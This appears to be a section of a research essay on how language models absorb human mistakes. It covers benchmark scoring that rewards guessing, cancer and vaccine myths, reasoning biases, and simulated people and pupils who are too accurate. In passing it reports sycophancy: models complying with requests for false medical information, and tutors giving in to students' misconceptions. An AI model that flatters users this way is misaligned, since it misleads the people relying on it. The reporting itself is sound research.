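The remaining source is how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. At $t = 0.9$, the deduction is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then average $0.8 - 0.2 \times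 9 = -1$ points by answering, so it does better to say that it doesn't know.

Models differ greatly in how much they guess. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, when GPT-5.5 didn't produce a right answer on AA-Omniscience, a test with 6,000 expert-level questions, it gave a wrong one about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. In the remaining cases, the models abstained or were partly wrong. Newer models have since replaced all three. Differences in training text are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, since the companies presumably use much of the same text.

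Asking the same question several times can help tell a copied falsehood from an invented one. When Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. A model that has learned a myth will tend to repeat it, so taking the majority answer won't remove it. Searching the web should help with an obscure birthday, but less with a myth that many websites repeat.

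### Mistakes in the prompt

A model can also pick up mistakes from its prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex, reports that Codex wrote worse code when the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs. This happened even when the prompt asked for correct code, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

Continuing a file's bugs is good performance for a system that predicts text, because a file with bugs near the top is likely to have more further down. Developers now also reward coding models for programs that pass tests, which should make the models less likely to continue bugs that the tests catch. This training doesn't penalize bugs that the tests miss, so the 2021 result may still apply to those.

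A patient's question can contain a mistake in the same way. In one example from *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), someone wrote that their 70-year-old mother had advanced lymphoma and that her companions said there would be no treatment, and asked what to expect. A model described end-of-life care without mentioning that advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable.

Zhu and colleagues built 585 questions around common cancer myths. Gemini 1.5 Pro fully corrected the myth in 27.2% of them, GPT-4-Turbo in 15.4% and GPT-4o in 5.8%. These failures don't seem to come mainly from ignorance of medicine. When three cancer doctors rated answers to 25 questions from real patients, GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the licensed social workers who had originally answered them.

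The low scores overstate how often patients would have met the problem, because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that had already fooled a model. They planned about 8,900 questions, three for each of 994 myths in each of three runs, and around 1,700 of these (roughly one in five) fooled the model completely. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, except for one released in January 2025.

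More recent models have done much better on well-known vaccine myths. Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 in July 2025. They asked each model about 11 myths from a German public health institute, using two prompts per myth. One prompt asked whether the myth was true, and the other claimed that experts agreed on it and asked for supporting evidence. Two medical experts judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth.

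Even with no failures in 66 answers, the true failure rate could be as high as about 4.5%, or higher if answers about the same myth tend to fail together. Reis and colleagues work for Pfizer, which makes vaccines, although the raters did not know which model had written each answer. The myths were also short and famous, whereas those in the cancer questions were hidden among personal details. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) tested four chatbots on 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination in March 2026. Gemini got 98% right and ChatGPT 86%. The questions covered vaccination in general, so ChatGPT's errors may not have been popular myths.

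### Human errors of reasoning

People also share faulty ways of reasoning. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) gave puzzles like this to a series of language models. The smallest models mostly failed to understand them. Larger models increasingly gave the intuitive wrong answer that people give. Those errors largely disappeared in the chat models, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. The chat models often wrote out their reasoning, but stayed accurate when the researchers prevented this.

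People also accept invalid arguments more readily when they already believe the conclusion. One example is the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, as you can see by replacing "roses" with "dogs". Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, found the same tendency in language models.

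A predictor could learn this habit even if its training text contained no faulty arguments. True conclusions are more common than false ones in most writing, so "roses are flowers" is a likely continuation whatever comes before it. The 2026 study of everyday reasoning mentioned earlier still found people and models failing on similar questions.

### Whether later training removes a myth or hides it

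Kalai and colleagues conclude that training after imitation, such as rewarding the answers people prefer, reduces common misconceptions. TruthfulQA's creators likewise found that, on their benchmark, chat models score well above base models of similar general ability. A chat model that rejects a myth might have lost the tendency to assert it, or might still have that tendency but not show it in ordinary answers.

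Some evidence suggests that models retain the myth after training. The results for GPT-3 show that changing the prompt, without further training, can greatly alter how often a model states falsehoods. *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes how models can still produce long, scientific-sounding justifications for vaccine scepticism and alternative cancer treatments. A chat model can also write dialogue for a character who fears broken mirrors, which it couldn't do if training had erased the superstition.

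Other evidence suggests a deeper change. The chat models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested avoided intuitive errors without working through the puzzle first, so they weren't just catching a wrong answer before giving it. The models in the vaccine study rejected even myths that the user claimed experts accepted. Larger base models now do better on TruthfulQA before any training for truthfulness. This is weaker evidence, because their training text may include the benchmark and discussions of it.

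Erasing myths completely would be a poor goal, because a model has to know the myth about advanced lymphoma to notice it in a worried relative's question. The model should avoid asserting the myth to someone who sincerely wants the truth, which is close to the aim of quality-labelled training and of Scientist AI. However, an unusual prompt may lead it to assert the myth again. Researchers could measure this risk by briefly training a chat model on unrelated posts from internet forums, then comparing how quickly it returns to old myths with how quickly it picks up newly invented ones.

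### Whether raters put their own misconceptions back

The people who rate a model's answers have misconceptions too. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Responding to Common Misconceptions* cites an American study in which more than 94% of participants held at least one medical misconception. If every rater prefers the answer they believe, training by reward will favour the answer that most raters believe. A myth believed by 40% of raters would lose 60% of its comparisons with the truth, but training would favour a myth believed by 60%, much as it favoured the biased answers that Horter and colleagues' simulated raters usually picked.

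Real raters can look things up. The person who answered 94% of TruthfulQA's questions truthfully had only the internet and about two minutes per question. This may be why training on human ratings seems to have made models repeat well-known myths less often overall, since those are the myths that reliable websites refute.

We can learn little from that success about misconceptions that almost nobody has challenged. Raters would reward them and test writers would mark them as correct, so a model could repeat such a mistake and still get full marks. TruthfulQA's answers all have supporting sources, which reduces the problem but also limits the test to mistakes that someone has already corrected. Even there, an outside researcher who checked 100 questions disagreed with the answer key on 7% of them. Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were the researcher's own mistakes.

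Raters can also reintroduce misconceptions they don't hold. If they prefer agreeable answers, training will teach the model to agree with whatever the user believes. *When helpfulness backfires* examines how overemphasizing helpfulness can lead models to comply with requests for false medical information. Reis and colleagues cite research in which training models to sound warmer made them less accurate. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) proposes testing AI tutors for this. A student defends a misconception, for instance by appealing to authority or using technical terms in the wrong context, and the test records whether the tutor gives in.

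## Simulated people, where too much accuracy is the fault

A chat model that rejects popular myths is more useful to someone who wants the truth, but worse at simulating someone who believes those myths. Systems built to stand in for people should make the mistakes those people would make. For example, market researchers question simulated customers, AI tutors practise on simulated pupils, and engineers test self-driving software among simulated drivers.

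### Answers too good to be human

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) reran four well-known studies of human behaviour with language models simulating the participants. Each prompt described the experiment and named a participant, such as Ms. Huang, and the model filled in what that participant did. In three of the studies, the best model's results closely resembled people's. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, for example, 75 of 100 simulated participants kept giving electric shocks to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 real ones.

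The fourth study asked for facts that few people know exactly. The prompt told participants not to look anything up and to guess if they were unsure, and each model answered under 1,500 different names. One question was the melting point of aluminium, which is 660°C:

| Who answered | Median answer | Spread of the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| People | 240°C | 532 |
| GPT-3, trained only to predict text | 435°C | 887 |
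| text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model | 660°C | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 660°C | 0 |

On each of the ten questions, most of text-davinci-003's simulated participants gave exactly the right answer, even for the number of chromosomes in a dog (78). Aher and colleagues called this "hyper-accuracy distortion". They ran every model at temperature 1, so a low temperature can't explain it. They suspected that the cause was the later training that makes models more truthful, but OpenAI had not published enough detail to confirm this.

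The basic GPT-3's answers varied, as people's did, but not in the same pattern. Asked to convert 100°C to Fahrenheit, it gave a median answer of 100, while the people's median was 200 and the right answer is 212.

The same distortion can appear in fiction. Aher and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how long a trip to the Moon would take. The child counts on her fingers and toes, divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour, and gets 3,982 hours.

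### Whether newer models still do it

Models released in 2025 still had the problem. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated people over 50 who had taken part in a European survey. One question asked how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest. The correct answer is €2,420, but someone who forgets the interest on the first year's interest would say €2,400.

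When the model had only seven facts about each person, such as age, country and income, nearly all the simulated people got the sum right. About 58% of their answers would have to change to match the real ones, which implies that only around four in ten real people had answered correctly. Adding each person's roughly 175 other survey answers cut the mismatch to 37%. A simple statistical model trained on real answers to the same question had a mismatch of 23%. Privacy rules limited Garzón and colleagues to a small model, Qwen 3 14B, that they could run themselves.

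A pension company that relied on the first set of simulated savers would conclude that its customers don't need compound interest explained to them.

In a much broader test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*) used GPT-4.1 to build "digital twins" of real people, giving it each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a right answer, and their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only 0.20.

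The twins' average answer to a question missed the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations. A survey of eight to ten real people would typically be about as far off. Adding more twins wouldn't fix this, because they would mostly err in the same direction.

Peng and colleagues also tested for the default effect, people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. The twins showed it strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model had been trained on accounts of the classic experiment. Famous studies are a poor test of a simulated person, because a model can repeat a published human mistake without being prone to it.

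Newer models did not solve the problem. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 gave the best results overall. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), larger models generally came closer to the range of human answers in business experiments, but their answers still clustered around a few values where people's answers varied widely. Today's leading models came out after these tests and contain even more knowledge, so their makers would probably have to train or prompt them specifically to make the mistakes people make.

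Richer information about each person seems to make simulations more accurate. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes simulations of 1,052 Americans and compares their accuracy with how consistently the same people repeated their own answers two weeks later. This is a fair standard because people don't always answer the same way twice. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, a simulation that matches 68% of their original answers does 85% as well as they did.

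### Centaur

Another remedy is to train a model on people's recorded choices, right or wrong. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this with the language model Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and fine-tuned the model to predict each choice. They called the result Centaur.

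Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average loss on these participants' choices was 0.44, which corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%. The average loss was 0.58 (about 56%) for the original Llama and 0.56 (about 57%) for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat the task-specific models in all but one experiment.

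In an earlier study, people learned to predict other people's moves in simple games but struggled with moves that a computer generated. Centaur also had this weakness, correctly predicting the human moves 64% of the time and the computer's moves 35% of the time.

But Centaur lacked some basic human limits. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested its short-term memory. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven. This is another example of hyper-accuracy, even though Centaur was trained specifically to behave like people.

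A model can also predict people well without behaving like them. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times and switches once, when the first machine stops paying. The rule "same choice as last time" predicts nearly every choice correctly, but it would never switch if it played by itself.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar gap in Centaur. They had it play a game in which one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swapped halfway through. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing the machine that now paid out less often. In a card-sorting test it hadn't been trained on, it kept using old rules and lost track of new ones much more often than people do. These extra mistakes would mislead a researcher as badly as missing ones.

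Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself, and reported that it earned about as much as people in one slot-machine game and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur chose the better machine as the same game went on, and found that it did not improve as people do. So a simulation can match people on one measure and fail on another, and researchers need to check the measure that matters for their study.

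Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, questioned whether Centaur follows the experiments at all. They replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to always answer "J". A person would have obeyed, but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices, and did so better than the specialised psychological models. Its predictions were worse than with the real instructions, so it wasn't ignoring the text completely, but it seems to rely partly on patterns in the sequence of answers.

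Other critics object that prediction is not explanation. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, told The New York Times (2025) that prediction here is "a red herring", because the researchers built Centaur without a theory of how people think. Binz agreed that Centaur doesn't yet provide one. This objection is serious if the aim is to understand the mind, but if someone only needs a stand-in for people, the findings about digits and slot machines matter more.

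Even a flawed simulation of people can help researchers develop theories. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, had AI agents propose theories of how people choose between two products, test them on Centaur and revise the weaker theory, for 25 rounds. The two final theories predicted the choices of real people in ten separate experiments with typical errors of about 14 and 18 percentage points, compared with about 33 and 40 points for two standard theories. Theories the same system developed using those ten experiments did only slightly better than the best one developed on Centaur.

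Three members of this team had helped to build Centaur, but the test on real people makes the result fairly convincing. Jagadish and colleagues explain that a simulator can help choose between theories if it is right about the behaviour on which the theories disagree. Estimating a quantity, such as the share of people who understand compound interest, demands more accuracy. For such estimates, *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out a statistical framework for using simulated participants, requires them to reproduce human behaviour without error. It also recommends collecting at least some real answers.

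### Pupils who stay wrong for the right reason

A simulated pupil has to make the same mistake consistently. Suppose a child always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one, whichever is on top. The child will answer 26 to 52 − 38, where the right answer is 14, and 35 to 71 − 46, where the right answer is 25. If a tutor only says "Check that again", the child will probably get 26 again. An explanation of borrowing might change the answer.

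*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) calls this property misconception faithfulness, meaning that the simulated pupil keeps the faulty reasoning until feedback addresses it. A language model that can already subtract may drop the mistake as soon as the tutor hints at disapproval. Developers who train a tutor on such a pupil reward the tutor for asking "Are you sure?" instead of explaining. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that a tutor can learn shortcuts that work only on its simulator, and reports that teachers still find simulated pupils unrealistically attentive and consistent.

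In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026), models learned misconceptions only when the training examples included the intermediate steps as well as the wrong answers, no matter how much data was used.

Simulated pupils let researchers test the effects of bad teaching, which would be irresponsible to try on struggling children. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) used more than 5,000 simulated tutoring conversations to compare how tutors performed with different information about the pupil. In one condition, the researchers gave the tutor a wrong diagnosis of the pupil's difficulty.

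### Customers who are too easy to help

Developers also use language models to play the customers of AI agents. A real customer may forget the order number, change their mind or lose their temper. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much like one another and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. They also gave more positive feedback than people did. More capable models weren't necessarily more realistic as users.

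Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, worked with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on online shopping tasks. They found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse than they were on the hardest ones. Changing the model that simulated the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar agents tested with different simulators. The simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English, so a company relying on them could miss problems that affect those customers most.

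### Traffic that makes mistakes

Self-driving software needs to cope with other people's bad driving, and simulated traffic that never makes mistakes can't test this. Suppose real drivers pull out dangerously in front of a car at one junction in 10,000. Car A avoids a collision in 99% of these cases and car B in 90%. Over a million junctions, each car meets 100 such drivers, so A crashes once and B ten times. In perfect simulated traffic, neither crashes, so the developer can't tell that B is ten times as dangerous.

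*Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) reports a test of one driving program in two kinds of simulated traffic. The program had no accidents in 5 million short trips through SUMO, a widely used simulator whose traffic is designed not to crash, but had 276 in 5 million trips through more realistic traffic.

Traffic that errs too often is misleading too. If simulated drivers pulled out ten times as often as real ones, car B would crash 100 times, and its developer might make it so cautious that it held up everyone behind it. Plain imitation can cause this problem. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained a network on recordings of a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The network copied normal driving well, but its simulated cars crashed unrealistically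 often because the recordings contained too few dangerous moments for it to learn from.

Yan and colleagues therefore added a check for approaching conflicts. It usually corrects the vehicles' movements but sometimes lets the dangerous behaviour go ahead, with a probability they tuned to real crash records. In about 15,000 simulated hours, the traffic had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout.

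This close match partly results from the tuning, so the near misses are better evidence of realism. Yan and colleagues measured how close vehicles came to each other and how soon one vehicle entered a patch of road after another had left it, and both measures closely matched real traffic. They caution that people may drive differently around automated cars, which recordings of ordinary traffic wouldn't show.

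Other researchers add mistakes to traffic models directly. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a simulator that inserts human errors at rates based on Michigan crash data. Its successor, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), links each error to the types of crash it causes and assumes that doubling an error's frequency doubles those crashes. That assumption would fail for crashes that require two drivers to err at once, since doubling both error rates would quadruple those crashes.

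### When the simulation gets another job

Human mistakes are useful in simulated people because they harm nobody and inform decisions, such as whether to release a tutoring program or put a self-driving car on the road. They are also harmless in a chess engine that blunders like its opponent, since the game is only practice. The same mistakes become harmful if someone later uses the model to give advice or to act.

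This could easily happen with digital twins. Peng and colleagues note proposals to have them negotiate, work or even date on someone's behalf. A twin that copied its owner's misunderstanding of compound interest could agree to a bad loan. The owner would presumably want it to keep their tastes and priorities but get the arithmetic right, which is the third view's aim. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested had the knowledge but captured too little of the person each one was meant to imitate.

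Training a model to make mistakes can also damage its other abilities. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics*, models that learned to imitate a pupil with one misconception got worse at solving problems, although mixing correct examples into the training reduced the damage. A school that reused such a model to mark homework could end up teaching the misconception. Models trained as tutors, to know the whole range of pupils' misconceptions, stayed accurate but needed much more data for each misconception.

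Centaur kept its scores on standard ability tests after training on human choices, but those scores don't make it a good adviser. If someone described a real investment decision to it as an experiment, it would predict what a typical participant would choose, and the person could easily mistake the prediction for a recommendation.
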